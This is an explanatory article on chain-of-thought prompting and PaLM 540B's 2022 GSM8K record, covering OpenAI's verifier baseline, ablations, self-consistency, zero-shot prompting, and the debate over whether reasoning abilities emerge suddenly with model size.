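# Chain-of-thought prompting and PaLM 540B's record on GSM8K (2022)

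## School maths problems and the record before 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model to solve problems that take several steps. The user puts a few solved examples before the question, each showing the working as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own working before it answers. A team at Google Brain published the technique in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper's second version, dated 6 April 2022, added its best-known result, which used PaLM 540B, the largest version of Google's PaLM language model. The technique raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 18% to about 57%. This beat the record that OpenAI researchers had set in 2021 by training one model on thousands of solved problems and a second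 model to check the first model's solutions.

### Language models, fine-tuning and prompting

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and PaLM 540B has 540 billion.

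OpenAI introduced the GPT-3 family of models in 2020, and its largest version has 175B parameters. LaMDA, a Google family built for conversation, ranges from 422M to 137B parameters. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, has versions with 8B, 62B and 540B parameters.

Two common ways to apply such a model to a particular task are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of that task alone, usually thousands of them. This changes the parameters, so the developer ends up with a separate copy of the model for each task. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes a handful of solved examples, or exemplars, into the prompt, followed by the new question, and the model continues the pattern. In standard prompting, which GPT-3 made popular, each exemplar consists of a question and its final answer with nothing in between.

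### GSM8K

Word problems have occupied AI researchers since Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT program of 1964, as *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* recounts. In 2021 they still gave the largest language models trouble. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K to measure how much. It holds about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and about 1,000 for testing, each with a solution in ordinary language. A problem takes between two and eight steps, nearly all of them addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the team judged that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The solve rate counts final answers only. One problem and its solution, lightly reworded, run as follows:

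> A kennel keeps three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food does the kennel need for a week? The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms. That is 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day, or 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms a week.

Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, and a model that writes one token after another has no built-in way to go back and correct itself. A fine-tuned GPT-3 175B multiplied each breed's daily ration by seven but left out the number of dogs, and answered 56.

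Earlier collections were small, or repeated a few templates with the numbers changed, so a model could score well by recognising the template. OpenAI paid people to write new problems for GSM8K. Freelancers produced the first thousand, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organised the rest. The writers could draw on seed questions from GPT-3, and the team computed similarity scores between problems to catch reused templates. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any whose answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller sample, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement.

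Some errors remained after all this. One of the three sample problems printed by Cobbe and colleagues concerns 36 sodas and six people at a party, of whom three drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 sodas drunk and 14 left over, but the printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total drunk and gives 11 as the answer. With mistakes in a few per cent of the solutions, a system that answered every problem correctly would score slightly below 100%. This did not matter while the best systems were getting little more than half the problems right.

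### OpenAI's verifier

As a baseline, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 problems and their written solutions, then had each model generate one solution per test problem. The models often got the arithmetic wrong, so all of them used an external calculator. The team marked up equations in the training solutions, and when a model wrote a marked equation at test time, a program calculated the result and inserted it after the equals sign.

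The fine-tuned 175B model solved 33% of the test problems, according to the figures that Wei and colleagues later charted beside their own. Accuracy rose slowly with model size. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that the solve rate would keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and estimated that fine-tuning would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to reach 80%. They called the extrapolation naive, and it does go far beyond the few model sizes it was based on, but it was reason enough to look for something other than a bigger model.

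Their alternative was to let the model try many times and train a second model, the verifier, to choose among the attempts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems for only two passes through the set, against 20 for the baseline. With longer training its solutions to a given problem grow too alike, and the later steps depend on variety.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, about 750,000 in all.
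3. Label each solution by its final answer: correct if the number matches the known one, incorrect if it does not. Nobody inspects the working, so a solution that stumbles on the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.
4. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions, so that it takes in a problem and a proposed solution and puts out the probability that the solution is correct.
5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them all with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

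Adding a verifier brought the 175B system to 55%. OpenAI's announcement compared the system with a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset, while the system scored 55% on the same problems. A 6B generator with a 6B verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175B model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equated with a thirtyfold increase in model size.

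Cobbe and colleagues reported limits to the method. With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit, apparently because it memorised the answers. In tests with the 6B models, sampling more solutions improved results up to about 400 per problem and then began to worsen them, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The team took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on rough cues and did not check the argument. The record also required thousands of human-written solutions, two rounds of training and a hundred attempts at every question.

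### Written steps before chain-of-thought prompting

The generator in this system always wrote its working before its answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6B model to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its solve rate on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They published this result before the Google Brain paper appeared.

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues had used the idea earlier, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). They collected more than 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale that leads to the answer. They trained a model from scratch to produce a sequence of small instructions, some of which wrote out words of the rationale while others did the arithmetic, and then to choose one of five options. It got 36.4% right, while the baselines stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. Because the baselines wrote rationales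 too, this gap measures the benefit of the arithmetic instructions rather than of written steps. The evidence for the rationales themselves is a remark by Ling and colleagues that learning fails without them, because there are too many possible programs to search between a question and a bare answer, and the rationale supplies milestones along the way. Even with rationales, most of the problems the model solved needed only one or two operations.

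Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had language models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the problem is, so if the answer has to come first, all the work has to fit into that amount. Writing in the scratchpad gives the model more rounds of calculation, and it can refer back to what it has already written. For the sum 29 + 57, the scratchpad holds the digits and the carry at each stage of long addition.

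Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 1B parameters on sums of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models without one failed at every size tested. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, models without a scratchpad failed completely and those with one improved as they grew. The benefit seems to come mostly from writing the steps at the time of answering, rather than from the extra information in the scratchpad training examples. A model trained with scratchpads and then trained further to answer directly did not do noticeably better than one that had never seen a scratchpad.

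One experiment by Nye and colleagues is especially relevant to what came next because it used prompting without fine-tuning. They gave a 137B model four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and then a new one to solve. The model got 8.8% right when the examples gave only the answers, and 20.1% when they worked out each term separately. In a similar test on predicting the output of short synthetic Python programs, the scores were 11% and 26.5%. The second figure depends on a change in the marking, because the model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name and would have scored about zero under the original rule. As a next step, Nye and colleagues suggested rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it learn to use the scratchpad without being shown how.

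A later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought by describing a scratchpad as a managed workspace, in which later steps reuse stored results. The two differ more in layout than in mechanism, since in both cases the model writes tokens and then conditions on them. The steps in Nye and colleagues' scratchpads follow a fixed algorithm in a fixed notation, while a chain of thought is ordinary prose.

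People outside research had found the same trick more than a year earlier, some of them while playing AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game in which GPT-3 continued the player's story. According to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, players and early users of OpenAI's programming interface noticed in July 2020 that GPT-3 got most simple multiplication wrong but could often get it right if they staged a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem step by step. Gwern's reading list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes 2020 threads from the message board 4chan, one of which uses Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels, as the character.

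Gwern also offers a toy model of why this should help. If a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 90% per step, it solves 81% of two-step problems and 43% of eight-step problems. At 99% per step, it solves 92% of eight-step problems. Splitting a problem into smaller, easier pieces raises *p*, and a small rise in *p* greatly improves accuracy on long problems.

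In an April 2026 article in The Atlantic, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", the journalist Alex Reisner argued that the AI industry has been copying the players' trick ever since they discovered it. The dates show that the players came first, but the claim of copying is more doubtful. Gwern, who publicised the discovery at the time, describes the academic versions as rediscoveries, and Wei and colleagues trace their own idea through Ling, Cobbe and Nye. The screenshots and forum threads also don't establish how often the trick works, on what kinds of problem, or with which models.

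Nye and colleagues had put worked steps into a prompt before the Google Brain team did, but they used a model of one size and computations whose correct steps a researcher can write down by rule. Word problems have no such rule, and the systems that could handle them had learned from thousands of human-written solutions, which are costly to collect. Standard prompting didn't require these solutions, but it did badly on word problems and often improved little as models grew. Wei and colleagues set out to get the benefit of written steps from a handful of exemplars in plain English, without fine-tuning, and to test this systematically. In the later versions of their paper, the tests cover arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol manipulation on five families of models, ranging from a few hundred million parameters to 540B.

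## The eight-example prompt and the score it produced

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and placed the same eight before every GSM8K problem. Their paper opens with an illustration of the format, which runs, lightly reworded:

> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. How many tennis balls does he have now? He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make another 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.

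In standard prompting, the exemplar about tennis balls goes straight from the question to "The answer is 11." That problem is not in the prompt that produced the record. The prompt's eight problems concern trees, parked cars, chocolates, lollipops, toys, computers, golf balls and bagels, and none takes more than two steps. GSM8K problems take up to eight steps, so on the longer ones the model has to write a longer solution than any in its prompt. Wei and colleagues did not test different wordings to see which scored best.

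### From prompt to score

In one problem that PaLM 540B solved, a gardener cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the question is how many pieces she gets. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A program joins the eight exemplars and the new question into a single text, which stops where the answer should begin.
2. PaLM continues the text by greedy decoding, which means that the software picks the most probable token every time. Each problem therefore gets one attempt. For the wire, PaLM wrote that 4 feet is 4 × 12 = 48 inches, that 48 / 6 = 8, and that the answer is 8.
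3. If the researchers are using the external calculator, a Python program recomputes each equation in the finished chain of thought and carries any corrected result into the equations that follow.
4. Another program reads off the number after "The answer is", a phrase that the model copies from the exemplars, and compares it with the known answer.

The arithmetic for the wire was correct, so the calculator changed nothing. In another problem, with 3 rose bushes, 25 roses on each bush and 8 thorns on each rose, LaMDA 137B set up the correct product, 3 × 25 × 8, but calculated it as 300. The calculator corrects this to 600. Unlike OpenAI's calculator, Wei and colleagues' version runs after the model has finished writing, and it can correct arithmetic but not a badly chosen step.

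### The scores from January 2022 to the final version

The January 2022 version of the paper tested only LaMDA. The 137B model solved 14.8% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, and 19.5% when the calculator was added. This was more than twice its score with standard prompting, but well below the 33% of OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 and the 55% of the system with a verifier.

*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model on 4 April (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), gave PaLM's record score as 58%. The second version of Wei and colleagues' paper gave the details two days later, and the final version changed the figures slightly.

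| Version of the paper | Model | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Chain of thought and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LaMDA 137B | 6.3% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 6 April 2022 | PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| Final | PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 58.6% |

The April version compared its 58.1% with the 60% scored by a small sample of children OpenAI had tested, and Narang and Chowdhery also noted that the two scores were close.

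OpenAI's 55% was achieved with a calculator, so it should be compared with PaLM's score with a calculator. That score is 58.1% in the April version, a lead of 3.1 points, and 58.6% in the final one, a lead of 3.6. Wei and Zhou (2022) also compare the scores this way, for fairness, in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*.

The test set has 1,319 problems. If a system has a true solve rate of *p*, its score on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.4 percentage points here. If two such scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so two equally good systems would differ by at least 3.6 points about 6% of the time and by at least 3.1 points about 11% of the time. Both systems were tested on the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could be more precise, but that would require both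 sets of answers.

The lead looks even smaller in other papers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists OpenAI's system at 57%. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports only 54.9% for PaLM 540B with chain-of-thought prompting, so the same model's score can vary by a couple of points between sets of tests.

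PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems (about 236) with standard prompting and 56.9% (about 750) with chain-of-thought prompting. The 39-point difference is more than twenty standard errors, so sampling error hardly matters for this comparison.

PaLM roughly matched OpenAI's system using eight worked solutions instead of 7,500 and one attempt per problem instead of a hundred. Part of that result was due to the model itself, which was about three times the size of GPT-3. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, solved 48.7% of the problems when given the same eight examples. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that PaLM also benefited from splitting numbers into single digits.

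### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to test whether that part matters. The April version reports three ablations for PaLM 540B on GSM8K. None used a calculator, so the comparable scores are 17.9% for standard prompting and 56.5% for full chains of thought.

When the exemplars gave only an equation before the answer, PaLM solved 21.7% of the problems, so writing down an equation does not fully explain the gain. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which mixes up minutes and points. The correct total is 9. The faulty equation also equals 9 by coincidence, so a calculator would have corrected the answer without fixing the reasoning.

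Poor arithmetic explains much of the equation-only result on LaMDA 137B. With a calculator, the model's equation-only score rose from 5.7% to 15.2%, while full chains with a calculator reached 19.5%. With the calculator, equations alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement over standard prompting that full chains gave. Wei and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if they had reported a comparable figure for PaLM.

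Written steps also give the model more rounds of calculation before it answers. To test whether the extra calculation alone could raise the score, the team had PaLM write a row of dots in place of the steps. It solved 17.7% of the problems, no better than with standard prompting. However, the row was only as long as the equation needed for the problem, so it gave the model less extra calculation than a full chain of thought would. The test therefore doesn't show whether a longer row would help.

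PaLM scored 18.0% when the exemplars put the same worked solutions after the answer. In that order, the model writes its steps too late for them to influence its answer. If the solutions helped only by bringing out relevant knowledge from the model's training, they should have helped in this position too.

### Other exemplars and other tasks

PaLM was expensive to run, so the team tested different exemplars on LaMDA 137B. Two more of the paper's authors independently wrote solutions to the same eight problems. In the final version, the original solutions scored 14.3% on GSM8K, and the two new sets scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse set scored 11.1%. Three sets of eight problems and solutions drawn at random from GSM8K's training data scored between 12.6% and 12.7%. Every set beat standard prompting, which scored 6.5%, but the best set scored about 1.6 times as high as the worst.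 Changing the order of the exemplars made little difference.

The wording mattered more on some other tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's solutions and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% with standard prompting. In early attempts to get a model to reverse a five-item list, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

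Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K. In the final version of their paper, they count two that were right by luck in the main text but only one in the appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside to eat. LaMDA calculated that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number remaining, without subtracting the two groups from 36. The count depends on how strict the reader is. In a problem where 14 of 40 pieces of pie were left over, LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 and that 26 were left, then gave the correct answer, 26. Wei and colleagues classed this chain as sound with minor flaws.

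The researchers also read 50 chains that had led to wrong answers. A small repair would have fixed 46% of them: 8% had only an arithmetic error, 16% had a wrong number in an equation, and 22% were missing one step. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, in almost every case because the model had misunderstood something in the problem.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not help on every benchmark. In the April version, it raised PaLM's score from 28.5% to 95.7% on MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, but only from 91.6% to 94.1% on a set of one-step problems. On ASDiv, a varied collection of school problems, PaLM's score fell from 73.9% to 68.6%, and adding a calculator brought it back only to 72.6%. GPT-3 did not improve on two sets of commonsense questions. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model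 is large, and standard prompting improves little with model size.

### Voting over many chains

PaLM's record lasted weeks at most. On 11 May 2022, five weeks after the paper's second version, Wei and Zhou were already reporting 74% for the same model and exemplars using a technique called self-consistency. Wang and colleagues, a team that overlapped heavily with Wei's, had developed it from the idea that several correct lines of reasoning can lead to a hard problem's answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

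The software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, with some limits, instead of always taking the most probable one, and produces 40 chains of thought for each problem. A program reads off the final answers and returns the most common one. With this method, PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain worked less well than counting all votes equally.

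In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, which uses output from a LaMDA model, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With greedy decoding, the model added three and four, multiplied $2 by those 7 eggs instead of the 9 left over, and answered $14. A calculator would not have helped, because the multiplication was correct. Five sampled chains gave 26, 18, 14, 18 and 18, so a majority vote gives the correct answer, $18.

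Unlike OpenAI's verifier, self-consistency needs no second model and no training, but it is less efficient than the original method because it makes 40 attempts per problem.

The fifth version of Wei and colleagues' paper added Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex solved 63.1% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, so PaLM no longer had the highest score in that paper either.

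### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues showed that much of the gain is possible with zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains no solved examples. They gave the model only the question, followed by "Let's think step by step". They then fed its output back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
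|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight exemplars with answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 48.7% | 56.9% |

The sentence alone produced about four-fifths of the gain that the worked exemplars gave over the bare question for text-davinci-002, and about two-thirds for PaLM. Both models could evidently already write useful solutions to school maths problems, and mostly needed a cue to do so before answering. The exemplars still added 8 points for text-davinci-002 and 14 for PaLM, and combining them with the sentence took text-davinci-002 to 51.5%. With self-consistency, PaLM reached 70.1% without exemplars, close to the 74.4% it reached with them.

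The sentence did not help on every task either. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, adding it lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Exemplars and GSM8K today

Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought without being asked. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary models to think step by step but did not ask reasoning models to, partly because OpenAI's guide to o1 advises against it.

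Worked examples now add little even for capable models outside this group. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Wei and colleagues' eight examples to several families of openly available models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Every prompt also asked the model to reason step by step, so the experiment measured what the examples add to that request.

Much of the exemplars' apparent benefit came from how the answers were scored. The instructions were to put the final answer inside a formatting command that draws a box around it, but common scoring programs extract the last number in the output, so they misread some correct answers. Models given exemplars tended to finish in a form the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the stronger models usually did as well or better without exemplars. Replacing half the words in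 the exemplars with "XXX" did not hurt the performance of the 72B version of Qwen2.5, which suggests that the model was largely ignoring them.

Older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still improved significantly with exemplars after the correction. The 2022 result therefore holds for models of that period, while stronger models have learned during training what the prompt used to provide.

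GSM8K has become too easy to rank the best models. According to Vendrow and colleagues, leading models were scoring about 95% by early 2025, and some developers had stopped reporting their scores. Faulty questions account for many of the remaining errors. From a random sample of 300 test problems, the team discarded 26 as badly written, including one that changes the number of cattle stalls from ten to twenty partway through, and corrected the answer to another. Leading models still made some real mistakes on the elementary word problems that remained.

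Researchers still use GSM8K as a convenient test in studies of other subjects. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 GSM8K questions to test how models respond when the same text is split into different tokens. Its scoring program takes the last number in each output as the answer, the same rule that made Cheng and colleagues' first comparison misleading.

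## Whether the method needs a very large model

Wei and colleagues claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps only in models of around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models with fewer than 10 billion. The 100 billion figure comes from the LaMDA experiments of January 2022. Later versions of the paper kept that figure after adding PaLM and other model families, though the results from those families don't fit it very well.

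### Scores by model size

These are the GSM8K solve rates in the final version of the paper, without a calculator. UL2 is another Google model, and GPT 175B is text-davinci-002.

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
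| GPT 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |

The team also tested four smaller LaMDA and GPT models, and all four did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. In total, all seven models below 10B parameters did worse, so the harm is probably real, but these models solved few problems even without it. PaLM 8B solved about 11 fewer problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. LaMDA 8B's correct answers fell by half, from about 42 to about 21.

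The benefit starts below 100 billion parameters. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B gained 20 points, tripling its score, while LaMDA 68B gained only 2.5. LaMDA 68B improved much more on MultiArith, from 8.7% to 32.4%. The only model of known size tested between 8B and 62B was UL2 20B, which barely changed, so these results can't show where in that range the gain on GSM8K begins.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped even PaLM 8B on some other tasks. It raised the model's score from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith, and from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The size at which the method starts to help therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

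### What the larger PaLM got right

To see why model size helps, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in 7. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of the errors in each group.

Wei and colleagues suggest that models gain both understanding and logical skill as they grow. Their comparison of PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B is weak evidence for this, because it included only problems the smaller model had failed. Any second model with somewhat different weaknesses would solve some of those. Counting the problems that PaLM 62B solved and PaLM 540B missed would have made the comparison fairer.

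The paper offers two simpler explanations for the smallest models' results. Their arithmetic is poor, and they often write a chain that never reaches an answer the scoring program can read. The second problem could explain some of the harm from chain-of-thought prompting, because a model that answers immediately produces a number, which is sometimes right.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

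In June 2022 an overlapping team, Wei, Tay and colleagues, described this pattern as emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they extend the term to techniques that do nothing, or do harm, until the model is large enough. They list chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems as emerging at LaMDA 68B, and scratchpads for eight-digit addition at only 40M parameters. They also say that the size at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it.

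By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. That would matter for safety as well as maths, because tests on small models would not predict a dangerous ability in a larger one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their formula has the same form as Gwern's toy model, except that *p*, the chance of getting each step right, rises as models grow. For a five-step problem, the solve rate is *p*<sup>5</sup>.

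| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right, out of five | Whole problem right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

A researcher who gave credit for each correct step would see steady progress from one model to the next, whereas marking only the final answer makes that progress look like a jump from solving almost no problems to solving most of them.

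Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump at the largest size. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With a larger test set, even the small models were right more often than chance. The team also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or none.

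Schaeffer and colleagues' formula can be applied to PaLM's GSM8K scores, although they did not test that benchmark. If every problem took five steps, solve rates of 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% would correspond to step success rates of about 53%, 79% and 89%, a steady climb that slows towards the end. The five steps and their independence are only assumptions, but the original scores don't show much of a jump either. PaLM gained 26 points when its size increased about eightfold, and another 27 after a further increase of about ninefold.

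The scoring rule cannot explain why chains lower small models' scores, since both columns of the table use the same rule. Partial credit would not settle the question either, because an answer without working has no steps to credit. The formula suggests that chains may hurt weak models because each step is another chance to go wrong. A model that gets each of five steps right half the time solves about 3% of problems, which is worse than guessing directly and being right 5% of the time. As models improve, both rates can rise smoothly until, at some size, chains score higher than direct guesses. The change from harm to benefit would then be real, but it would not require a sudden change inside the model.

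Wei, Tay and colleagues had already called the scoring objection incomplete in 2022. They wrote that it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance, and that some emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, which have no steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answer the second point by saying that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. Testing the first point would require grading the steps written by models of many sizes, which neither paper did for GSM8K.

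### Thresholds in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues defended emergence but tied it to pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training is a model's initial training on general text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens.

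On GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, all three models scored near zero until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none clearly improved on GSM8K.

A loss threshold can look like a size threshold. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

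*L*(*N*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability requires a loss below η, the model needs at least *N*<sub>0</sub>(η − *L*<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup> parameters. Since more training text also lowers the loss, a smaller model can reach the same threshold by training for longer.

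Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold still appeared with smoother scoring. They used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct option. That probability stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They also criticised one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Lower scores are better. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with full confidence averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither model's answers depend on the question. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly while a model learns only to spread its probabilities more evenly across the options.

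This is a good reply for multiple-choice questions. But Du and colleagues did not apply a smooth measure to GSM8K, so errors compounding over several steps could still explain the flat start there. Their figure of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same text, tokenized the same way.

The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic whichever measure is used. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total rise in score by the typical rise from one model size to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point rise between the last two.

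Experiments on small models have also found abrupt differences under continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous error score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length. These results make it harder to dismiss every jump as an effect of scoring, but they concern much simpler tasks than GSM8K.

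*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a third view from Lu and colleagues, that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of learning from exemplars, memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that researchers check whether a jump in performance persists when they change the scoring rule, test questions and prompt, and that they look for a mechanism behind it. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

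### Size and training

Model size only partly explains the 2022 scores. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B scored twice as much as LaMDA 137B, which has more than twice as many parameters. An appendix to the January version of Wei and colleagues' paper reports that the original GPT-3 davinci did about as well as LaMDA 137B, which scored 14.8% in that version. The later text-davinci-002, presumably the same size as davinci, reached 46.9%, so whatever OpenAI changed in its training roughly tripled the score.

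Smaller models soon caught up with PaLM. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models. Llama 2 70B solved 56.8% of GSM8K with one attempt per problem, almost exactly PaLM 540B's score, with about an eighth as many parameters. Larger models in the family still did better than smaller ones, and Llama 2 7B scored 14.6%, about the same as LaMDA 137B.

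Liu and colleagues wanted to know how small a model could be and still solve GSM8K. They had GPT-3.5 write variations on the 7,473 training problems and solve each one with a short Python program. This produced 12.3 million problems for about $3,600. They discarded programs that would not run but did not check whether the answers were right.

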